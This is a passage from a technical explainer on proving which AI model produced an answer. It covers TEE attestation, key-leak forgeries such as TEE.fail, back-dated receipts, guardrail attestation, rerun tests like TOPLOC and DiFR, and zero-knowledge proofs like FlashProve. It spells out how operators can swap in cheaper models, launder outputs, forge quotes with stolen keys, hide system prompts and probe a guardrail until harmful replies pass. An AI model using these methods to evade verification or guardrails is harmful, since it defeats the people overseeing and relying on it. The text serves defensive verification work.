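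AMD has been more willing to act on another of Shen's findings. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes how an attacker with physical access can run code on the security processor in chips up to the EPYC 9005 series. AMD considers this attack outside the threat model but began releasing fixes in November 2025.

### What one leaked key does to signed answers

In the running example, the operator could buy a second TDX server, extract its provisioning key and leave the first server untouched. When the user's software sends a nonce, an unprotected program writes a quote. The quote contains the approved measurements and commits to the nonce, a signing key the operator made, and a GPU report from a rented H100. Intel's certificates are valid and the patch status is current. The 4-bit copy then writes the answer, the program signs a receipt with the hash of the published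 8-bit model, and all eight steps succeed.

The same provisioning key can support any number of false servers at once. Short-lived signing keys don't prevent the forgery, because the operator can certify a new one every hour. A public log of approved software doesn't prevent it either, because the forged quote contains the measurement of a version in the log.

People other than the operator can also use a leaked key. A user who extracts one from a machine at home could forge a quote for the operator's approved software and sign an outrageous answer that the model never gave. The operator can protect itself by also signing every receipt with an ordinary key of its own, so that only the operator, or someone who has stolen both keys, could forge one.

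### Revocation and back-dated receipts

Intel issues the certificates for provisioning keys, can revoke them, and publishes the list of revoked ones. But somebody must first discover that a key was stolen. A forged quote that copies the approved measurements looks like a genuine one, and an operator who uses a stolen key has no reason to reveal the theft. The researchers' forgery contained nonsensical measurements, so a verifier that compared them with reference values would have rejected it.

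After revocation, a live check correctly fails, but old receipts are harder to verify. A forger can give a receipt any date and nonce, so an auditor with a receipt dated before the revocation can't tell whether the approved software signed it then or the operator forged it later.

A log helps if the operator can't rewrite it. Suppose the operator steals the key on 1 March 2027 and Intel revokes the certificate on 10 September 2027.

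| Date in the receipt | Date it entered the log | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 | The receipt existed before the theft, so the stolen key didn't produce it |
| 1 December 2026 | 5 May 2027 | The operator could have back-dated it |
| 5 May 2027 | 5 May 2027 | The date is right, but the operator could have forged the receipt that day |
| 1 December 2026 | Never | The operator could have written it at any time, even after the revocation |

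The auditor knows when Intel revoked the certificate but not when the theft happened. Accepting everything logged before the revocation would let in six months of possible forgeries, while rejecting everything from that chip would also make its genuine receipts worthless. An operator that regrets an answer could exploit this by publishing its own provisioning key and claiming that anyone could have forged the receipt. The log makes that excuse harder to believe for receipts logged long before the key became public.

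Someone other than the operator must keep the log, and outsiders should hold copies of its regularly published root hash so that nobody can insert a backdated entry unnoticed. The log should record hashes of the receipt, the quote and the GPU report together. The user's software can submit these hashes itself.

### Proving who guards the processor

A stolen key can still be traced to the chip it came from. Intel's certificate for each provisioning key includes an identifier for the processor, and AMD's chip-derived attestation keys are also specific to one chip. The verifier can therefore check whether someone it trusts guards that chip. Most of the replies to TEE.fail use some form of this check.

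| Reply | Whom the verifier has to trust besides the chip maker | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor allow-list | Whoever compiles the list and guards the machines | In use by several blockchain services |
| Intel's platform ownership endorsement | The machine's owner, or whoever signs for the owner | Draft standard and first tools, for Intel only |
| *TEE Anchor* | The organisation that certifies its own machines | Open-source prototype for Intel, AMD and Arm |
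| Proof of Cloud, registry | Human witnesses and the data centre they visited | Early, with no searchable public registry |
| Proof of Cloud, tied to a TPM | The cloud provider | Research prototype on Google Cloud |
| Stronger memory encryption | Nobody else | Needs new processors |

Allow-lists are the simplest defense. The verifier accepts quotes only from listed processors, so a key that an attacker extracts from their own unlisted server is useless. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* found that every blockchain network that responded publicly to the attacks either already restricted who could take part or began to do so afterwards.

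A list of trusted platform identities does not help if someone stole a platform's key before it was listed. In the Intel forum question *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, Elod points out that somebody could take the key from a processor months or years before it is installed, for example if the processor is second-hand. *TEE Anchor* suggests that the new owner reset the platform's identity at deployment. Someone the verifier trusts has to perform or witness the reset, and the list must contain only the new identity. Until Intel revokes the old key, someone who has it can still fool verifiers who ignore the list.

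#### Endorsements from the owner

A platform ownership endorsement is a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. Owners, cloud providers or server fleet managers sign these statements, not Intel. The verifier compares the machine's identifier in the statement with the one in the attestation evidence. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies the format. *Platform Ownership Endorsements* (Benny_Intel) announces the first version of Intel's generator, which extracts the identifiers that the statements need.

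The endorsement format has no built-in way to revoke an endorsement, and Intel's generator makes endorsements valid for five years by default. If the owner sells a server after two years, the buyer could present the server's old endorsement for another three. Bronk and colleagues advise issuers to keep the validity period short, and a verifier of receipts could require this.

*TEE Anchor* applies the same idea across chip makers. An organisation sets up its own certificate authority and signs the identifier of each processor it manages. It can then publish a list of revoked machines without waiting for Intel or AMD. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on TDX, which is negligible even for a single answer. AMD has an older equivalent for cloud providers, an attestation key that identifies which provider runs the machine, but not every organisation can use it.

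#### Proof of Cloud

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, one of two related efforts that go by this name, keeps a joint record of which processors are in which data centres. At the level now in operation, people check in person that a provider controls the machine, and a majority of members must approve each addition to the record. This avoids relying on one company's word, but it is slow, and an inspection can't show who opened the server afterwards. The alliance plans continuous monitoring but hasn't deployed it.

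Rezabek and colleagues describe a protocol that automates the link. Many servers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records which software the host started. The cloud provider certifies its TPMs, and the protocol compares the TPM's record with the TDX quote to show that both came from the same machine. *TEE Anchor* cites delays of 300 to 550 milliseconds for TPM evidence, which is acceptable once at startup but not for each answer. It also notes that a TPM adds weaknesses of its own. The prototype by Rezabek and colleagues works with TDX, and they say SEV-SNP lacks the runtime measurements the protocol would need.

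#### When the owner is the operator

These methods again require some trust in the data centre's owner. Rezabek and colleagues argue that this trust is reasonable because a cloud provider caught attacking its own servers would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. The argument is convincing when a reseller rents its servers from a large cloud.

The evidence the reseller can show today depends on the cloud provider. When *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* appeared, Google signed no statement that an ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP virtual machine was in one of its data centres. Someone could start Google's published firmware in a basement and get an attestation that looked the same. Microsoft's Azure does sign such a statement, but outsiders can't match the software running beneath the customer's virtual machine to its published source. Amazon's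 Nitro also provides one, but Nitro has no memory encryption, so it offers no defence against Amazon staff with physical access.

The argument fails for a laboratory that runs its model in its own data centre. If the laboratory endorses its own machines, the verifier is again relying on the operator's word. The endorsement has to come from somebody independent, such as a hosting company that controls access to the racks or an auditor who seals them. Between rival states, a cloud company in either country would not be independent enough, since its government could pressure it. Inspectors whom both sides accept would have to watch or seal the servers, starting before the chips are installed.

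Guards also don't stop an attack that needs only software. If a data centre lets a customer rent a whole Milan server and change its firmware, the customer might extract the root seed remotely. The owner would have to block firmware changes or leave Milan machines off its list.

### Stronger memory encryption

Better encryption would remove the need for a trusted guard against these attacks. Intel's older SGX for personal computers changed the ciphertext with every write, even when the data stayed the same, so an observer couldn't learn anything from repeated ciphertext. But it supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory, and Intel gave up that protection to reach 1 TB on servers. The weights in the running example take up 70 GB, about 140 times the old limit.

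Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't change the memory encryption engine, so current processors can't go back. Intel does offer a mode that checks memory integrity on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. It says this gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory accesses. An integrity check can't detect TEE.fail, because TEE.fail only reads the traffic and doesn't change it.

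A chip maker might protect only the memory that holds keys, which would be far less than 512 MB. The protection would have to cover the receipt's signing key as well as Intel's attestation programs. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret's software directly and took one of its private keys from memory, without needing any of Intel's keys.

Once such processors are on sale, a verifier could refuse quotes from older ones, because each quote's certificates come from the chip maker and identify the platform. The verifier would still have to trust the chip maker, which, according to *TEE Anchor*, knows each attestation key or the secret behind it. The Trustless TEE Initiative wants to remove that dependence too, by using open chip designs and keys derived from tiny physical variations in the silicon. It has a four-year programme to develop the signing chip alone.

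## What a valid signature does not show about the model

If no key has leaked and all eight checks succeed, the user in the running example knows that approved software on genuine chips loaded files with a specific hash, received a specific prompt and signed a specific answer. The user can still be wrong about which model the files contain, where the words came from and whether the answer is typical.

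### From a hash to a model

A hash identifies a set of files, but somebody still has to establish which model they contain. In the running example, anyone can do this by downloading the published 8-bit weights, hashing them and trying them out. With a closed model, only the laboratory has the files. If it publishes a hash under the name of its best model, outsiders can confirm that the same files produced Monday's and Friday's answers, but not that those files contain its best model. A laboratory could train a small model to imitate its large one and publish the small model's hash under the large one's name from the start, and every receipt would still be valid.

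A valid signature also does not show that a model does as much computation as its advertised size implies. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a paper on proving AI outputs without trusted hardware, cites the Hollow-LLM attack, in which an operator fills a nominally large model with zeros or simple patterns, so that it has the advertised number of parameters but needs far less computation.

For closed weights, the best remedy is to link the model hash to test results rather than to a model name. If an auditor tests the model inside a TEE, as Schnabl and colleagues propose, the audit report can include the hash. A regulator who finds the same hash in a receipt then knows that the tested files produced the output, whatever the laboratory calls the model.

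Modified models are harder to identify because changing a single weight changes the whole hash. Suppose a bank fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter model on its own documents. The receipts now contain an unpublished hash, so a verifier can't tell the fine-tuned copy from an unrelated model. The framework of Chantasantitam and colleagues also covers fine-tuning, so the bank could fine-tune the model in a TEE and show which model it started from without revealing its documents. The verifier needs such an attestation for every step from the published model to the one in use. It also has to get the approved values from a trusted authority, since it can't recompute hashes of confidential data. Even then, the verifier learns only which process ran, not whether the new model is as safe as the old one.

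Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior without changing its original files, by training an adapter, a small set of extra layers that software attaches to the finished model. If the manifest leaves out the adapter, the receipt shows the published hash for a model that behaves differently. The loader should therefore hash everything it loads and refuse later additions.

### Code that rewrites the answer

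The response hash covers the text that the software delivers, which may differ from the text the model wrote. Serving software often changes answers for good reasons, such as to remove the model's private reasoning. But suppose the approved software also replaces any answer about a certain drug's side effects with "I can't help with that." The model hash and response hash would both be correct, and a regulator would wrongly conclude that the model refuses such questions.

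Approved software can also save money at the customer's expense. Song's examples are reusing cached answers to similar earlier questions and misusing speculative decoding. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, which is faster than generating each one with the large model. If the software skips the check, the answer comes from the small model, even though the large model is loaded in memory and its hash is correct.

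A receipt can include separate hashes of the raw output and the delivered text, with a reason for any difference. The software produces both hashes, so someone still has to read its source code. Reviewers can miss flaws. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, overlooked a privacy flaw in Venice's encrypted service. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software that the Phala, NEAR AI and Venice services run on.

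In November 2026, according to Miller, an attacker also exploited a flaw in the program that serves models inside NEAR AI's TEE. The hardware worked as designed throughout. A measurement only identifies the program that started, so a program with a serious bug still has a valid measurement. An intruder who can run code inside the TEE may be able to get any text signed.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

A verifier sometimes cares more about the code around the model than about the model. An AI agent, a model that can also use tools such as web search, often has a guardrail, a program that blocks unsafe requests or replies. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent's developer can prove that a particular guardrail ran while keeping the agent private.

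The guardrail g is part of an open-source wrapper program f. The wrapper starts inside a Nitro TEE, which measures it, and only then loads the developer's private agent A. All the agent's messages and tool calls pass through the wrapper. For a prompt x, it produces

r = g(x, A)

and obtains an attestation with the measurement of f and the value

d = Hash(x, r).

The user builds f from its source code, compares the measurements and recomputes d. If both match, the wrapper with this guardrail handled this prompt and returned this reply. The measurement doesn't cover A.

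Jin and colleagues tried changing a line of the guardrail's code, a byte of the attestation and the text of the reply. Verification failed in all 210 attempts. They also measured the delay, using one guardrail for harmful content and another that checks facts on the web:

| Step | In the TEE | Without a TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 checks for harmful content | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 30% |
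| The agent replies to the same prompts | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38% |
| Loki checks facts | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 28% |
| The agent replies to the same prompts | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 25% |

Making the attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The paper gives the average increase as 34%, which matches the mean of the first two rows, but the mean of all four is 30%. The server cost 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent, mostly because a Nitro TEE has to hold the entire program in memory.

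The test agent used GPT-5.1 through an outside service, and Llama Guard also ran outside the TEE. The wrapper can check that it has reached the genuine service, but the user must trust that service to report correctly which model answered. The attestation proves that the guardrail's code made the call.

Jin and colleagues warn against advertising such a proof as proof of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard caught only 54% of unsafe examples, so the rest would have passed with a valid attestation. A dishonest developer can also test harmful replies against the open-source guardrail until one gets through. If the unmeasured agent can run commands inside the TEE, it might bypass the guardrail, so they suggest limiting what the developer loads to prompts and other text that can't run as code. They also advise users to accept only guardrails that outsiders have tested thoroughly.

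### Prompts that dictate the answer

Even with no filter or guardrail, the user may have dictated the answer in the prompt. A user who wants to embarrass a bank can tell its chatbot, "Repeat this sentence: we hide our losses." Many models will comply, and the software will sign the result. If the user publishes the answer and the receipt without the prompt, the model will seem to have written the sentence without being told to. Readers need to see a prompt that matches the request hash before they attribute an answer to the model.

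The operator can put the same instruction in the system prompt, which users normally can't see, and the receipt's hash of that prompt doesn't reveal its content. The operator can also use a hidden prompt to instruct a cheap model to identify itself as an expensive one, so asking a model for its name proves very little.

The conversation history is a third place to hide an instruction. Many services let the user's software send the earlier turns with each request, so a user can invent a turn in which the model promised a refund and then ask the model to confirm the promise. The history hash will match the invented conversation. Linking each receipt to the previous one, as Tsyrulnikov suggests for AIR, would expose the invented turn because that turn has no receipt.

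The reliable remedy is to show the entire context to an auditor who can check the hashes. If the operator considers its system prompt a trade secret, measured software inside the TEE could compare the prompt with the answer and report the longest passage they share. This would catch a plain instruction to repeat a sentence, but not a prompt that spells the sentence backwards and asks the model to reverse it.

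### One published answer out of many

With the full context disclosed, a receipt still covers only one run, and a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a certain kind of answer has probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model gives a shocking answer to a prompt 1% of the time, 300 independent runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one. A campaigner can therefore run the prompt 300 times and publish the worst answer with its signed receipt. The receipt is accurate, but readers will mistake a rare answer for the model's usual one.

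The software could derive its random draws from the nonce, the prompt and a secret, so that an exact rerun would nearly always give the same answer. But changing the nonce or adding a comma to the prompt would produce new draws, so this works only if the person who relies on the answer chooses both the nonce and the exact wording.

For a safety test, it is better to log the prompts and the number of runs beforehand and publish every receipt. The auditor wants to know how often the model misbehaves, and three bad answers in 300 runs are much more informative about this than one signed example.

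### Faults in GPU memory

The model hash describes the weights as they were when the software loaded them. A failing memory cell or a stray particle can later flip a bit. If the weights are stored as signed 8-bit integers, flipping the top bit changes a 3 into −125. One bad weight among 70 billion will usually make no visible difference, but a fault can also hit a more sensitive value and damage the answer. The receipt would still attribute that answer to the published model.

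Data-centre GPUs such as the H100 have error-correcting memory, which repairs a single flipped bit in a block and detects most double flips. Error correction in memory doesn't detect mistakes in the GPU's arithmetic. The operator controls the server's power and cooling and could use them to try to cause faults, although it would be very hard to steer the model to a particular answer this way.

The serving software should check the GPU's error counters before it signs, and stop signing after an error that the memory couldn't repair. It can also rehash the weights in GPU memory periodically. It could test the arithmetic by applying Freivalds' check to a sample of matrix products. To settle a dispute about one old answer, somebody has to run the model again.

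### Answers without a receipt

A missing receipt doesn't show where a text came from. A user who copies an answer into an email usually doesn't copy the receipt, and if they correct even one comma, the text no longer matches the signed hash. The operator may also run the same model on a second server that signs nothing, and anyone can run an open-weight model at home without signing its outputs. A laboratory therefore can't disown a harmful answer just because it has no receipt, and a teacher can't conclude from a missing receipt that a student wrote an essay.

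A watermark is a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words, so it remains when somebody copies the text. But it doesn't identify the model, because an operator can watermark a substitute model's output, as Song points out. A missing watermark is informative only when independent records cover everything that leaves the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes such records for treaties.

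### Rerunning the model despite rounding

The remedies so far still depend mainly on software reporting honestly what it did. A verifier who has the weights can instead test the computation by running the model again. It can't expect identical bits. Boniardi, Bishop and Haire (2025), in *Validation of GPU Computation in Decentralized, Trustless Networks*, explain that GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order, and that floating-point rounding makes the order matter. In 16-bit arithmetic, for example,

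(2,048 + 1) + 1 = 2,048, but 2,048 + (1 + 1) = 2,050,

because the format can't represent 2,049. Small differences like this pass from layer to layer and can eventually change a token. After that, the two answers diverge.

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the server records the largest values in the model's final hidden layer while the model writes. This layer is the list of numbers from which the model computes its token scores. The record takes 258 bytes for each group of 32 tokens, so the 400-token answer in the example needs 13 groups, or 3,354 bytes. The verifier runs its own copy of the model over the finished text and compares its values with the server's, allowing for rounding. This single pass, called a prefill, is faster than writing the answer because the model processes all the tokens together. Ong and colleagues report that this can detect unauthorised changes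 to the model.

An operator can get around this test by generating the answer with a model that needs less compute, then running the genuine model over it once to collect the right values. Song calls this laundering. To detect it, the verifier has to check how the software chose each token.

DiFR, by Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), can do this if the operator and the verifier use the same random seed. One way to sample is to add a random number gᵢ from the seed to each token's score zᵢ, divided by the temperature T, and choose the token t with the largest total. The verifier computes its own scores z′ᵢ and measures how far t falls short:

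shortfall = maxᵢ(z′ᵢ/T + gᵢ) − (z′ₜ/T + gₜ).

For an honest answer, the shortfall is usually zero, or slightly positive when two tokens almost tie. A substitute model often ranks other tokens higher, so larger shortfalls accumulate over the answer. DiFR can also compare compressed internal values. Song reports that it detects 4-bit quantization, the swap the operator in the running example wants to make, with an AUC above 0.999. This means a random sample from the 4-bit copy looks more suspicious than a random honest sample over 99.9% of the time.

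SVIP (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains a small program to recognise the genuine model's internal values. Song reports that it misses under 5% of substitutions and raises false alarms on under 3% of genuine answers. If an operator used a different model for one answer in 100, those upper limits would mean 95 correct alarms and 297 false ones in 10,000 answers. About three in four alarms would be false, so an alarm is a good reason to investigate but not enough to accuse the operator.

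TOPLOC and DiFR require the weights because the verifier has to compute the values the genuine model would have produced. The verifier also needs the full context, including any hidden system prompt, and DiFR's token test needs the seed. SVIP's recogniser must be trained by somebody who has the weights. In the running example, any auditor with a suitable GPU can run these tests. With a closed model, only the laboratory can, unless it gives an auditor a copy of the weights or runs the auditor's program in a TEE, which again relies on the hardware.

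Without the weights, verifiers must rely on statistical tests of the text. Song cites a finding by Cai and colleagues that one such test, model equality testing, fails when the operator substitutes 20% of answers or fewer. Boniardi and colleagues suggest training a model to give a set reply to a test question. Their example asks for the first three US presidents, whom most other models would also name correctly. Even with a better question, an operator who learned the reply could put it in a cheaper model's system prompt.

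### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show that certain weights produced an answer without revealing the weights. The operator first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights much as a hash does. For each answer, the operator writes the model's arithmetic as equations over a finite field and proves that they all hold.

The verifier doesn't have to check every equation. The proof system encodes them as polynomials, and two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If the verifier compares them at a random point from a field with N elements, a false claim passes with probability at most d/N. A hash of the earlier parts of the proof usually selects the point, so the operator can make one proof that anyone can check.

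FlashProve, which Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced, does this for Llama 4 Maverick. The model has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main costs:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Commit to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
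| Download the commitment | 6.5 MB |
| Prove an answer | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 |
| Send the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Check that proof | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads, or 21 on one |

*Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from this model. FlashProve proves 110 tokens per second, so it needs about nine seconds.

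Proving still takes far more GPU time than running the model. Song reports that it takes 71 to 93 times as long per GPU as prefill on an ordinary server with eight H100s. Generating an answer token by token takes longer than prefilling the same number of tokens, so the ratio should be lower for a typical chat answer.

*Sable* (2026), a competing system, calculates FlashProve's cost as 0.56 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per active parameter and token. If that rate held for the running example, with 400 tokens in the prompt and 400 in the answer, the proof would take

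70 billion × 800 × 0.56 picoseconds ≈ 31 seconds

on one H100. *Sable* needs 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds on a 32-billion-parameter model, but its proofs don't yet hide the weights. That doesn't matter for an open-weight model.

The proof also covers a different version of the model. FlashProve uses whole-number arithmetic and 4-bit weights, because the floating-point rounding of real GPUs is awkward to express in a finite field, while the customer in the running example paid for 8-bit weights. The change of arithmetic can also affect the output. According to Song, the provable and ordinary versions in a related system, *Seal, then sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026), agreed on only about 85% of tokens when both always picked the most likely token. An honest operator would have to serve the provable version or risk having no proof for the answer it delivered.

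FlashProve's developers wrote machine-checked proofs of its security, but Pogorelec notes that they don't promise that their paper, the formal protocol and the running code match. The developers also provide a slow reference verifier, which gave the same result as the fast one on every test.

A faster approach gives up some of this certainty. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the operator commits to the model's internal values with a hash tree and reveals only a few of them. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM, an older zero-knowledge system, took 388 seconds to make a proof. The method depends on different models producing distinguishable internal values, and it reveals some of the weights.

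### What FlashProve-Next changes

FlashProve-Next is a separate project by Liang Song, an independent researcher. The operator serves the ordinary floating-point model, records its internal values and commits to the record after the answer is finished. A hash then selects random parts of the computation, and the operator proves only those. Each part's result may differ from the expected result by a rounding tolerance. These differences don't build up across parts because each part starts from the recorded inputs.

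The commitment also covers the hidden system prompt and the sampling rule, so the operator can't change them for one answer without detection. The proof is designed to hide the model's weights, structure and private reasoning, but hiding the type of architecture is still future work.

The guarantee depends on a threshold σ, the share of the computation that is wrong. With k random samples, the chance of missing a cheat at or above the threshold is at most

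(1 − σ)ᵏ.

At σ = 0.5 and k = 105 samples, the probability that the hash selects only honest parts is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. An operator could retry until this happens, so Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts, which raises the bound to 2⁻⁴¹. Three separate groups of 105 samples bring the total to 315.

Errors below the threshold are not guaranteed to be caught. At the default setting, an operator could skip almost half the computation or replace almost half the tokens in every answer, which is 199 of the 400 tokens in the running example. Song argues that realistic cost-cutting, such as sending the whole request to a cheaper model, makes nearly everything wrong and so exceeds the threshold. This is reasonable for a customer who suspects overcharging, but not for a regulator who suspects that somebody deleted the word "not". Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving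 work, and still wouldn't guarantee catching a one-word change.

The prototype is far from ready for large models. For a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, it took about 570 seconds to prove a reply that had taken 5.54 seconds to generate, or 103 times as long. This test used 153 samples and an external random seed, and gave a weaker guarantee than the 315-sample version. A test on a 4-billion-parameter model used only six samples. A test on a 30-billion-parameter model covered one component, revealed some of the weights and didn't tie the result to the delivered answer. To reduce computation, Song suggests that operators commit to every answer but prove only 1% of them.

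In the tests that did run, the verifier accepted an honest proof and rejected 13 kinds of cheating, and the rounding tolerances caused no false rejections in about 3.8 million checks on newer NVIDIA GPUs.

FlashProve-Next still assumes that several cryptographic building blocks are secure, and Song hasn't finished the proof that the newest version of FlashProve-Next reveals nothing secret. Nobody has formally linked the code that builds the equations to the mathematical model. Honest operators also depend on GPU software keeping its rounding errors within the published limits, which Song tested on two generations of NVIDIA GPUs. The design excludes some cheats as too exotic, including one that would save an estimated 70% of the work of processing and storing the prompt in an 80-layer model.

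### Trusted hardware or cryptographic proof

Song objects that TEEs replace trust in the operator with trust in a chip maker's keys, firmware and resistance to leaks. TEE.fail and the Milan attack show that this objection is serious when the operator owns the machine. TEE schemes also need particular GPUs and don't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Song also dismisses signed receipts as statements by the party under suspicion, which is true if the operator holds the signing key but much less so if only attested software can use it.

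TEEs are faster than proofs. According to figures that Song takes from Cai and colleagues, a TEE reduces throughput on an H100 by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one, while a proof multiplies the work many times. TEEs are also more general because the hardware can measure almost any program, so the same kind of quote can cover a guardrail, a safety test or a fine-tuning run. A proof system needs equations for each new operation, and the first version of FlashProve-Next doesn't support sampling settings that users choose. A TEE can also hide the prompt from the operator, who has to see it to make either kind of proof.

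For most customers, attested receipts are the sensible choice. Parties that distrust the chip maker, such as rival states, could require receipts for every answer and proofs for a small random sample. At the overhead FlashProve reports, proving 1% of requests would add 71 to 93% to the prefill time, and proving 0.1% would add 7 to 9%. The operator must commit to all its answers before anyone draws the sample, or it could behave honestly only on the sampled answers.

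The table compares the four kinds of evidence, assuming sound hardware and cryptography.

| Claim | Operator's own signature | Attested receipt | Rerun with TOPLOC or DiFR | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed the answer after signing | Yes | Yes | No, small edits may pass | Yes, for the answer in the proof |
| These weights produced the answer | No | Yes, if the measured code is sound | Probably, within the test's error rates | Yes, for a whole-number version of the model |
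| The weights belong to the named model | No | Only with a trusted reference hash | Only if the verifier has the genuine weights | Only with a trusted commitment |
| No hidden instruction shaped the answer | No | Only if an auditor sees the full context | Only if the verifier has the full context | No, though FlashProve-Next fixes the hidden prompt in advance |
| A guardrail checked the answer | No | Yes, if the measured code includes it | No | No |
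| No memory fault affected the answer | No | No | Large faults would probably show | Yes |
| The operator didn't pick this answer from many | No | Only with strict rules on nonces and logging | Only with a seed and prompt fixed in advance | Only with a seed and prompt fixed in advance |
| A text without this evidence came from elsewhere | No | No | No | No |
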